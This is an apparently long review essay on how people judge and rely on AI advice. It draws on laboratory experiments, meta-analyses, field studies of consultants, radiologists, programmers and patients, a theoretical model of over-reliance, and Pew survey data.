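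Both research teams told people what kind of adviser they had and then observed which kind they preferred. That preference could reflect a belief about ability or a dislike of machines, and only the belief can be a misjudgement. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separated the two by asking people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions and varying what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. People may therefore be less biased against machines when they can see an answer than when they have only a description of the adviser.

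### What the meta-analyses add

Dozens of teams have compared attitudes to AI and to people, and several meta-analyses have pooled their results. In the most recent, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) pooled 95 articles with 82,751 participants and found that customers on average respond less favourably to AI agents.

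Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, measured this aversion across 440 comparisons. Responses to AI were 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to the human alternative. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the human alternative would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion has shrunk over time and is close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much people resist AI in daily life.

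*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a review of more than 160 studies, tests an explanation for the differences between tasks. The explanation is that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than people and the task does not call for personal treatment. Coders rated each task on both points, and the researchers split the tasks at the median rating. The table shows the results in standard deviations, where a positive number means that people preferred AI.

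| Perceived capability of AI | Need for personal treatment | Average preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +0.20 |
| High | High | −0.36 |
| Low | High | −0.40 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 |

The averages fit the proposal, but individual results vary a lot. Even for the kind of task where people preferred AI on average, the researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.26 to +0.66, so the next study could well find aversion to AI.

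The review also casts some doubt on the divide between objective and subjective tasks. Coders rated how much analysis and how much emotion each task involved, but the two ratings together did not significantly predict where people would prefer AI. Emotion made little difference after accounting for perceived capability. Among tasks where coders thought AI was capable, the average preference was +0.07 for the less emotional tasks and +0.18 for the more emotional ones. Among the other tasks, the averages were −0.53 for the less emotional and −0.50 for the more emotional. Castelo and colleagues' results may still fit this pattern, because calling a task objective also made people think algorithms would be better at it.

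The effect of a physical body is less settled. The review found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. The two reviews cover different studies and outcomes, so neither result reliably predicts how people will react to a particular robot.

### Whether trust follows performance

It is reasonable to trust AI more in domains where it performs better. The meta-analyses can't show whether people do this, because they did not measure AI's performance. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the capability review, coders rated how capable they thought AI was in each context. If the coders and the participants shared a misconception about what AI can do, the ratings would still predict the participants' preferences.

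The stock-index experiment is better evidence that trust can change when performance doesn't. Reliance nearly halved when the researchers changed their account of what drives share prices, though the algorithm was the same. This wasn't necessarily unreasonable, since an algorithm probably would do worse if prices really depended on intuition. But participants were relying on a theory of the task rather than a record of results. Castelo and colleagues say that people are mistaken to think algorithms lack the abilities that subjective tasks require. They also found that people doubted that an algorithm was better at such tasks even after seeing evidence that it was.

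This evidence is harder to apply to current systems because it is old. No article in the capability review dates from after 2022, so most participants had never used a modern chatbot. Someone who thought in 2019 that a computer could not write a decent love poem was largely right. Researchers would have to score current systems and people on the same tasks, and compare the scores with what users expect on each task, to find out whether trust now follows performance.

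### Experts and advice

Logg and colleagues also tested whether expertise changes how people use advice. They compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the chance of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the EU before July 2017.

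The public gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the roughly 30% that people typically give. Logg and colleagues note a similar finding about lawyers, who were less willing than law students to use a second opinion when estimating a jury's verdict.

Ignoring advice can be reasonable. If an expert's typical error is half her adviser's and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of only 20%. But the professionals had no special skill at guessing weights from photographs, where the advice was one pound off, and the advice on the three events came from a large forecasting tournament.

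According to Logg and colleagues, among participants who received algorithmic advice, the professionals' reluctance to use it made them less accurate than the public. This accuracy result is weaker evidence than the finding that the professionals took less of the advice. The researchers measured forecasting error with Brier scores, which run from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on the Tesla question, 1.55 on the sanctions question and 0.42 on the Britain question, an average of 0.68. Copying it would therefore have produced a worse score than answering 50% to all three questions, which would have scored 0.50.

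Chance also played a large part in how the advice scored. The sanctions came on 29 December, and Tesla fell 3,770 cars short of 80,000. If the sanctions had come a week later, the advice's average score would have been 0.18. The two groups differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the professionals were older on average.

Experts may neglect an algorithm because they overrate themselves rather than because they underrate the algorithm. In another of the paper's experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases. These participants weren't experts, but experts might show the effect more strongly because they have good reason to trust their own judgement.

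### Experts and errors

The professionals saw a single piece of advice on each question and no record of the adviser's mistakes. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied what happens when only some people can recognise the mistakes. They showed participants 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals with labels that supposedly came from an image classifier. In fact, an entomologist had written all the labels and deliberately made 21 of them wrong. A coloured overlay on each photograph marked the parts that identified the animal.

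About half of the 111 participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the others knew little about it. Within each group, half saw all the correct labels first and half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

Among the novices, it made no significant difference whether the system went from always right to always wrong or the reverse. They trusted it throughout, about as much after the switch as before, and overestimated its accuracy at the end. The detection-rate arithmetic predicts this for someone about as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one.

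The entomologists' trust depended heavily on whether they saw the system's correct labels or its errors first. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change afterwards. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, and it mostly stayed low. Only 8 of the 27 said that their trust had risen, though the last 19 labels were all correct, and another 11 said that they had never trusted the system. One participant noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its early mistakes had been "too scandalous".

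So the entomologists who saw the errors before the correct answers noticed that the system was unreliable but were slow to notice when it improved. Their caution is defensible because a system that has failed 21 times in a row could easily fail again. But they would almost never see such a sequence in practice. If a classifier is wrong 52.5% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets the first 21 labels wrong is roughly one in a million. Errors are usually mixed with correct answers, and the order would then probably matter less.

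In the experiment, expertise changed trust in the way one would expect if experts detect more errors, but the results don't include how many errors each group caught.

### When an expert's rejections are mostly mistakes

Expertise can help people catch errors and also make them reject more answers that are right. The balance between the two depends on how good the system is. Suppose an expert catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. (These rates are invented.)

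| Model's error rate | Errors she catches, per 100 answers | Correct answers she rejects, per 100 answers | Share of her rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 9.9 | 93% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but as the model improves, a larger share of her rejections are mistakes. Whether these mistakes do harm depends on what she replaces the rejected answers with. If her replacements are right 90% of the time, checking a model with a 5% error rate cuts wrong answers from 5 in 100 to about 2.4, but checking a model with a 1% error rate raises them from 1 in 100 to about 1.3. An expert who learned to be sceptical of a weak model could therefore do more harm than good a few versions later, unless she becomes less ready to reject its answers.

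How an AI system presents its limits may also affect experts and novices differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI financial adviser that sometimes declined to answer. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. People who rated their own financial skills highly were generally less likely to switch, but they accepted more advice when the adviser sometimes abstained, while people who rated their skills as low accepted less.

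One possible reason is that experts saw the abstentions as a sign that the adviser knew its limits, while novices saw them as a sign of incompetence. Participants rated their own expertise, however, and people can overestimate how much they know about money. Acceptance rates alone can't show which group judged the adviser better, because accepting more advice is an improvement only when the advice is right.

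### The same person in two fields

Crichton's "Gell-Mann amnesia" is a claim about one person who is sceptical in her own field and credulous outside it. Nourani and colleagues compared different people, so their results don't show whether an entomologist would behave like their novices when judging legal advice. Having seen a system misidentify common insects, she might check its legal advice too. Or she might have a professional's confidence in her own judgement and reject good legal advice without good reason.

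Logg and colleagues came closer, because their 70 professionals answered questions both inside and outside their field. The researchers chose the tasks so that the professionals would feel expert about sanctions and Britain's departure from the EU, but not about Tesla or the man's weight. However, their main analysis combines the four tasks, so it does not show whether the professionals took more advice on the unfamiliar ones. Even that comparison would not have tested Crichton's claim that people forget the mistakes they notice in their own field, because the participants never saw the adviser make such a mistake.

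A proper test could have doctors and lawyers each judge a model's medical and legal answers, some of which contain known errors. If each group trusted the model more in the other's field, the difference could not be explained by the model being better at law or by doctors being more trusting. Before judging the legal answers, half of the doctors would see medical answers with obvious errors, and the other half would see medical answers without any. If both halves then trusted the legal answers equally, the doctors would not have applied what they learned from the medical errors to law.

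The doctors might be sensible to ignore the medical errors, even though they would seem to have forgotten them. Ignoring them would be wrong only if the model's medical errors predicted its legal ones. To find out, the researchers would need to test many models, or many versions of one, and see whether those that are worse at medicine are also worse at law.

### Unequal detection or an illusion of understanding

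Detection rates explain why a novice might trust an AI system more than an expert does, but not why people trust a person more than a machine at the same task. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest one reason. They found that people think they understand how other people make decisions better than how algorithms do, even when they have little insight into either. The researchers attribute this partly to projection, because people assume that another person decides much as they would, but are less likely to assume this of an algorithm.

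This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that as tasks got harder for humans, people's confidence fell about twice as steeply when they judged a person as when they judged ChatGPT, so they projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but less than onto other people.

The experiments on dating advice and insect identification help to separate the two explanations. Far more people clicked on the advertisement for a human matchmaker than on the one for an algorithm, although hardly anyone can tell good dating advice from bad before the date, whoever gives it. The ability to see an adviser's errors therefore doesn't explain the preference, but a feeling of knowing how a human matchmaker thinks could. That feeling can't explain why novices trusted the insect classifier more than entomologists did, because the novices had no better idea of how it worked. The entomologists' ability to see its errors is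 a much better explanation.

The explanations also imply different remedies. If users miss more of a system's errors in unfamiliar fields, pointing out those errors should make their trust there more accurate. If users overestimate how well they understand human experts, asking them to explain step by step how an expert reaches a decision should help more, because they would discover how little they know about that too.

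### Knowing about AI and using it often

Researchers comparing people who know more and less about AI have more often measured how much they trust it than how well they judge it, and the results on trust conflict. *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, a study of 327 people's responses to scenarios, found that those more familiar with algorithms trusted them more, while familiarity with the task made no significant difference. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, people who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm is took less advice from both algorithms and people.

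*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) re-examines a 2025 claim that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. The reanalysis warns against combining different AI tools into one measure. Counting tools would make someone who has tried six tools once each look keener than someone who uses one chatbot every day, even though they have different kinds of experience.

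The conflict may be partly a matter of definition, since these studies measured different kinds of familiarity and different responses. A larger problem is that more trust does not necessarily mean better judgement. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. The participants then estimated how many they had got right, and the study compared these estimates with their actual scores. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version, which has two experiments and about 500 participants.

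Using ChatGPT improved people's scores, but they overestimated how well they had done. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that AI literacy may be very technical and may not help people much in working with these systems. Knowing how a language model predicts text does not show a person whether its answer to a particular logic problem is correct.

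Without AI, the people who do worst on a test usually overestimate their scores the most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI. Skilled people may have lost their usual advantage in judging their own work because the work was no longer entirely theirs. Another possibility is that relying on the same chatbot made people's scores more alike, so the pattern, which depends on differences between strong and weak performers, became harder to see. OpenAI has since replaced the version of ChatGPT used in the study, and a newer one might solve nearly all the problems, in which case participants who expected a high score would be right even if they were no better at checking the answers.

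The participants estimated their own scores, so the study measures their judgement of ChatGPT only indirectly. Someone who accepts a wrong answer as right overestimates both herself and the chatbot. Daniela da Silva Fernandes, who led the study, said that current tools don't help people learn about their mistakes. This is the problem of selective feedback again, and a reason to doubt that frequent use alone will make people better at predicting when a system will fail.

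*A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 participants for 18 days, longer than most experiments, as they made financial predictions with advice from an algorithm or a person. They tended to use algorithmic advice less when the advice was inaccurate, so people can respond to a poor record. But the study measured how much advice they took, and people can learn to use a bad adviser less without learning to tell which of its advice is bad.

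People who make financial predictions also soon learn from the market who was right, whereas many chatbot users never find out. Even users who keep track must repeatedly relearn what chatbots can do, because developers replace the models.

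## Field studies of reliance at work and in medicine

In most of the experiments described so far, a participant who misjudged an AI system lost a few cents or nothing. Consultants, doctors and patients can lose far more, which might make them more careful. Researchers have also run experiments with parents, management consultants, radiologists, programmers and members of the public facing a medical decision, using tasks much closer to those they encounter in ordinary life.

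People can also get poor results with AI without misjudging what it can do. Someone might describe her symptoms poorly, run out of time or have little reason to care whether the answer is right. Some of these studies rule out such explanations much better than others.

### Parents and a chatbot's strange mistakes

Dewey is a chatbot on ParentData.org, a parenting website created by the economist Emily Oster. It matches a parent's question to a stored one and shows the answer to that question, which the website's staff have already checked. If Dewey picks the wrong match, the parent gets sound advice about a different question.

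Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which parents asked the same question in different words and both got useless answers. For example, when a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the raters found both answers equally useless but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one misunderstanding than the other.

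In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited 905 parents and expectant parents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw three helpful conversations with the chatbot, Dewey, and then two useless ones. In the useless conversations, 451 participants saw errors a person might make, and the other 454 saw errors a person would not make. Trust in Dewey fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger in the second group. The drop in the share of questions participants expected Dewey to answer correctly was also larger in that group, by 80%.

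Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of more than 500 parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 49% of those who had seen human-like errors and 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% and 1.3%, respectively, used Dewey, or only about 15 people and 6 people. The researchers identified users by IP address, so they would have missed a parent who later used a different network.

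The result supports the laboratory finding that people judge a system by how foolish its failures would look in a person, and it suggests that this affects whether they use the system. Bad prompting can't explain the difference, because participants only read other people's conversations. The practical consequences of the errors can't explain it either, because the answers were equally useless.

It is less certain that the parents were mistaken. Both groups judged the same chatbot, but they had seen different evidence about it, and strange errors might be a sign of a worse system. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that they are not a sign of this in Dewey's case, because it returns the closest stored answer by a measure of similarity that differs from a human one. Parents also rated a large majority of its answers as very useful. The argument is persuasive for Dewey but harder to extend to chatbots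 that write their own answers. Researchers would need to compare many chatbots to see whether those with stranger errors also make more errors overall. Participants also gave up little by choosing the articles, which came from the same website.

### Consultants on a problem that GPT-4 got wrong

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) worked with Boston Consulting Group to test 758 of its consultants. The consultants had much more at stake, because their performance could affect their annual bonuses and supervisors were told who performed in the top fifth. The AI was the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced.

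Of these consultants, 373 advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed and tested the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone only pasted in the instructions and the material. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to prompt it.

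| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Together, the AI groups were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. (The paper's abstract says "19% less likely", but the relative drop is about 23%.) If the consultants with AI would otherwise have done as well as those without it, about 47 of them gave a wrong recommendation because they had access to GPT-4.

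The other 385 consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. It therefore made sense for consultants to use GPT-4 in general, and the hard part was recognising the case where they shouldn't rely on it.

Poor prompting probably explains some of the failures, because the researchers designed the brand case to require human guidance. But consultants who received prompting advice scored about 10 points lower than those who didn't. Although that gap could be chance (p is about 0.08), it doesn't support the idea that a little training would have solved the problem. Time pressure is an unlikely explanation, since the AI groups finished sooner than the consultants without AI, all three groups had the same incentives, and the firm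 does not reward speed once work meets its deadline.

Overreliance fits this pattern best, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the consultants' answers, not how likely each consultant thought GPT-4 was to be right. Some may have doubted its recommendation and still not bothered to work through the interviews themselves.

The wrong recommendations were also harder for other readers to spot. Graders who did not know the right answer rated incorrect recommendations written with GPT-4 roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence than those written without it, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. In laboratory studies, people also gave more credit to longer and more assertive answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At a consulting firm, the person misled might be a client who never knew that AI was involved.

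The study shows that skilled, motivated people can do worse with AI on a familiar kind of task. It can't show how often this happens, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a single case that they knew GPT-4 would fail. They acknowledge this limit and note that a new model can succeed at a task that earlier models couldn't do.

### Radiologists who gave AI the wrong weight

While the consultants may have trusted AI too much, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave it too little weight. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's prediction about a case and whether they saw contextual information that the AI did not have. The context improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not, even though Dreyfuss and Raux describe the predictions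 as high-quality.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. The effects of these errors depend on whether the AI agrees with the radiologist.

Suppose that, before anyone looks at an X-ray, a patient is as likely to have pneumonia as not. The radiologist's reading puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour. The AI's prediction, taken alone, puts them at 4 to 1 in favour or 4 to 1 against. If the two opinions rested on independent evidence, she could multiply the odds:

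$$\text{combined odds} = r \times a^{w}$$

Here $r$ is the odds from her own reading, $a$ is the odds from the AI, and $w$ is the weight she gives the AI's odds, where 1 is full weight. But she and the AI have looked at the same image. In the extreme case, the AI has already picked up everything she noticed, so her reading adds nothing and she should adopt the AI's odds.

| How she combines the opinions | Chance of pneumonia if the AI agrees | Chance of pneumonia if it disagrees |
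|---|---|---|
| Correctly, in this extreme case | 80% | 20% |
| As if they were independent | 92% | 43% |
| As if independent, with half weight on the AI | 86% | 60% |

The two errors partly cancel out when the AI agrees with her, but when it disagrees, both bias her towards her own reading, and she thinks pneumonia is likely when it probably isn't. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a good AI system can fail to help when a second opinion matters most.

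The researchers supplied the predictions, so prompting played no part. The results are only partly about misjudging AI, because a radiologist could know exactly how accurate the system is and still forget that it had examined the same image. In a busy hospital, time pressure and fear of being sued would also influence how much she relied on it.

The low weight on AI fits the earlier finding that national security professionals took little advice from any source. But radiologists who give AI too little weight on average can still be misled by its mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which incorrect AI outputs led radiologists away from correct diagnoses they would otherwise have made.

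Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study, later wrote an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol arguing for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI. In the press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), he described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

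### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's trial of AI coding tools came closest to ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 programmers worked on real tasks in software projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they used the leading models of February to June 2025.

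When the programmers could use AI, their tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to make them more than 20% faster, and they still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. On average, they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with AI, but a programmer with the average error would have thought it took about 47.

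Poor prompting might explain why AI slowed the developers down, but not why they failed to notice the slowdown. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had little reason to rush, but that was equally true of tasks done without AI. They misjudged how AI affected their own speed. Someone might know exactly which of a tool's suggestions are wrong and still underestimate how long it takes to fix them.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the original programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

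METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. It believes the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

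This is likely, but it depends partly on the programmers' judgement. Holding back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most would lower the measured benefit only if their expectations were at least roughly right. In the first trial, they were wrong even about whether AI saved time on average. They may still have known which tasks it helped with most, since people can misjudge how much AI helps overall and still be good at telling where it helps more.

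The first trial's result therefore describes the tools of early 2025, while the overestimate may be more lasting. In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. Their median estimate for March 2025, in the middle of the original trial, was 1.3 times. The survey and the trial don't strictly conflict, because the survey respondents were different people and estimated value instead of speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the trial, although METR also suggests that they may have overreacted to it or do work that AI helps less.

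### Members of the public with a medical question

The programmers knew their own projects well, but someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache may not know which details matter or whether the answer makes sense. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they preferred.

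When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. In a summary of the study, Bean and colleagues made the stronger claim that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

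Much of the fall from 95% to 35% may come from what participants typed rather than from their ignoring good advice. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading answers. The overall figures could arise entirely from conversations going badly, if the models named a relevant condition in only a third of them and users always accepted it. They could also arise from users' judgement, if the models named a relevant condition almost every time and users picked it out only a third of the time. The 30 conversations suggest that problems in the conversations explain at least part of the gap.

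Participants were also acting out someone else's illness. A person with real chest pain would have more reason to get it right and would know more about the symptoms, but might also be frightened or in a hurry. All three models are now out of date, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Higher scores on medical exams would not show that they do, because the models in the trial already did very well when given all the facts.

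### Where the field and the laboratory differ

In the insect experiment, entomologists lost trust in a classifier as soon as its errors appeared, whereas novices hardly noticed. Expertise seems to have protected the consultants much less, although they were working in their own field. One likely reason is that an entomologist can see at a glance that a label is wrong. A consultant had to do the analysis she had just handed over to find out that GPT-4 had picked the wrong brand, and her expertise was little help if she skipped that work.

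The consultants relied on AI too much and the radiologists too little, and the form of the advice might explain the difference. A radiologist gets a prediction to compare with her own reading, while a consultant can get a complete, well-written argument before she has formed a view. But the studies also differ in profession, task and type of AI. Researchers would have to give the same professionals the same advice in both forms to test this explanation.

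None of these studies sorted work tasks by how many people get them wrong, so they offer no direct counterpart to the laboratory finding that people trust ChatGPT too much on easy mathematics problems and too little on hard ones. The parents' reaction to strange errors supports the idea of projection behind that finding, but the parents were judging misunderstandings, not tasks of different difficulty.

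### What users never find out

Because of selective feedback, even people who use AI every day can keep relying on it too little, by doing tasks themselves, or too much, by accepting answers without checking them.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, a theoretical paper by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, considers someone who supervises a machine that makes high-stakes recommendations, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. Because so much depends on each decision, the supervisor focuses on choosing what is best for each patient rather than on testing the machine.

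Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree about 200 patients, and she always follows her own judgement. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Patients | With cancer | What the doctor finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She orders a biopsy, the machine advised against it | 100 | 10 | The machine would have missed 10 cancers and avoided 90 unnecessary biopsies |
| She orders no biopsy, the machine advised one | 100 | 30 | Nothing, at least for now |

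If the doctor had followed the machine, she would have found 30 cancers instead of 10. But she sees only the 10 that it would have missed, so even if she keeps careful records, she may conclude that it is too dangerous to rely on. Some of the 30 patients will return later with symptoms, but by then she may not remember what the machine recommended.

*Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, points out that people may override a machine because their working conditions prevent them from learning whether it is better. This doctor looks as if she dislikes algorithms, but telling her to be more open-minded would not help much because she would still need to know what happened to the patients she sent home.

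People who see only the results of the options they choose necessarily get selective feedback, but how much this harms them depends on how often they experiment. In the 60-round study by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants got this kind of feedback, and most still found the best way to divide the problems. They could try the AI on both kinds of problem with almost nothing to lose. Doctors have less freedom to experiment, since they can't skip a biopsy just to see what happens.

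The programmers in METR's trials faced a similar gap in their everyday work. They normally do each task once, with or without AI, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment supplied that comparison across many tasks. When programmers began holding back tasks from the later trial, they removed some of the best evidence about whether their enthusiasm for AI was justified.

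Frequent updates make the problem worse. Suppose a lawyer tried a chatbot on contracts two years ago, found it hopeless and has used it only for emails since. Newer versions may be good at contracts, but she won't find that out by using them for emails. Qi and Wang add that users get confusing feedback because they use one system for so many kinds of task, and that some people expect AI to fail them because they think their case is unusual.

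### Can a better system produce worse work?

If workers keep misjudging AI, a more capable system may not improve results. Qi and Wang study this with a mathematical model. They assume that workers misjudge AI rather than testing whether they do, and they present no new data.

In their model, a worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker spends time $t$ checking and correcting the result. The AI succeeds alone with probability $1-e^{-\alpha s}$, where $s$ is its scale (roughly, how much computing power went into it) and $\alpha$ is how well that scale translates into success on this kind of task. The worker fixes a failed attempt with probability $1-e^{-t}$. With total working time $C$ and setup time $t_0$ per project, the expected number of successful projects is

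$$R = \left(1-e^{-\alpha s-t}\right)\frac{C}{t+t_0}$$

More checking makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows $s$ but may be wrong about $\alpha$, and chooses $t$ based on $s$ and what they believe $\alpha$ to be. The table applies the formula to invented values, with 100 units of working time and 1 unit of setup per project. The overconfident worker believes $\alpha$ is twice its true value, and the sceptical worker believes it is half.

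| AI's success rate alone | Successes, accurate worker | Successes, overconfident worker | Successes, sceptical worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 18% | 35.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 29% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| 39% | 42.4 | 39.3 | 40.6 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 18% to 29%, the overconfident worker thinks it succeeds half the time and stops checking its work, so her output falls below what it would be without AI. The sceptical worker checks more than she needs to but loses little by it. Once the AI improves further, the overconfident worker does better again because she has fewer errors to miss. Qi and Wang call this drop in output a "scaling paradox" and prove that it can happen only when people overestimate AI.

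This asymmetry depends on what the model leaves out. In the model, a failed project earns nothing but does no further damage, whereas a missed error in medicine or law can do harm that far outweighs the value of a success. Including that harm would make overconfidence even worse. On the other hand, the model's worker never learns from her results, whereas a real person who stopped checking and saw most of her projects fail would probably start checking again.

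The consultants fit the model fairly well, since those with GPT-4 spent less time on the brand case and got it wrong more often. But they all used the same version, so the study doesn't show what would have happened with a better one. Qi and Wang also cite METR's programmers as motivation for their model, but the programmers fit it poorly. In the model, people who overestimate AI spend too little time on each project, whereas the programmers overestimated it and took longer. The model could accommodate this result if AI added to each task's setup time, but it holds setup time fixed.

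## What surveys and recorded cases add

Experiments and field trials show how people handle tasks that a researcher picked. Surveys can reach a whole population, and court records show what happens outside any study.

### What the public and AI experts believe

In the second half of 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) asked US adults and AI experts whether AI would do various jobs better than the people who do them for a living. The experts were authors and presenters at recent AI conferences. 51% of them thought AI would be better at driving people around, compared with 19% of the public. The two groups nearly agreed about writing songs, at 16% of experts and 14% of the public. The share of the public who thought AI would do better ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnosis.

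The gap could reflect the experts' mistakes as well as the public's. Someone who presents papers on language models may know little about crash statistics, and experts may be too hopeful about their own field. In the same survey, 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. To find out who was right about driving, researchers would have to compare crash rates for human and automated drivers on similar roads. The remaining 81% of the public didn't all think that AI would drive worse, since they could answer "about the same" or "not sure".

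Even where measurements exist, they may not match the survey question. Someone asked about medical diagnosis might picture a model with a complete case history or a worried patient typing into a chatbot. In the UK trial of chatbots as medical assistants, the models did far better when given the full case than people did when using the models. The trial didn't compare the models with doctors, so neither result would settle Pew's question.

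*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and 20% had turned to them for medical advice. Among chatbot users, roughly 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 10% said chatbots hurt it. About 57% said chatbots helped how informed they were, and 10% said chatbots hurt it.

These answers measure how much help people think they get. The programmers in METR's first trial would also have said that AI helped their productivity, although it slowed them down. People have even more trouble judging how well informed they are, because someone who believes a false claim from a chatbot will feel better informed.

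General attitudes to AI are also a poor guide to what people think it can do. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but people under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society (48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over). Some people may fear AI's effects because they think it works well.

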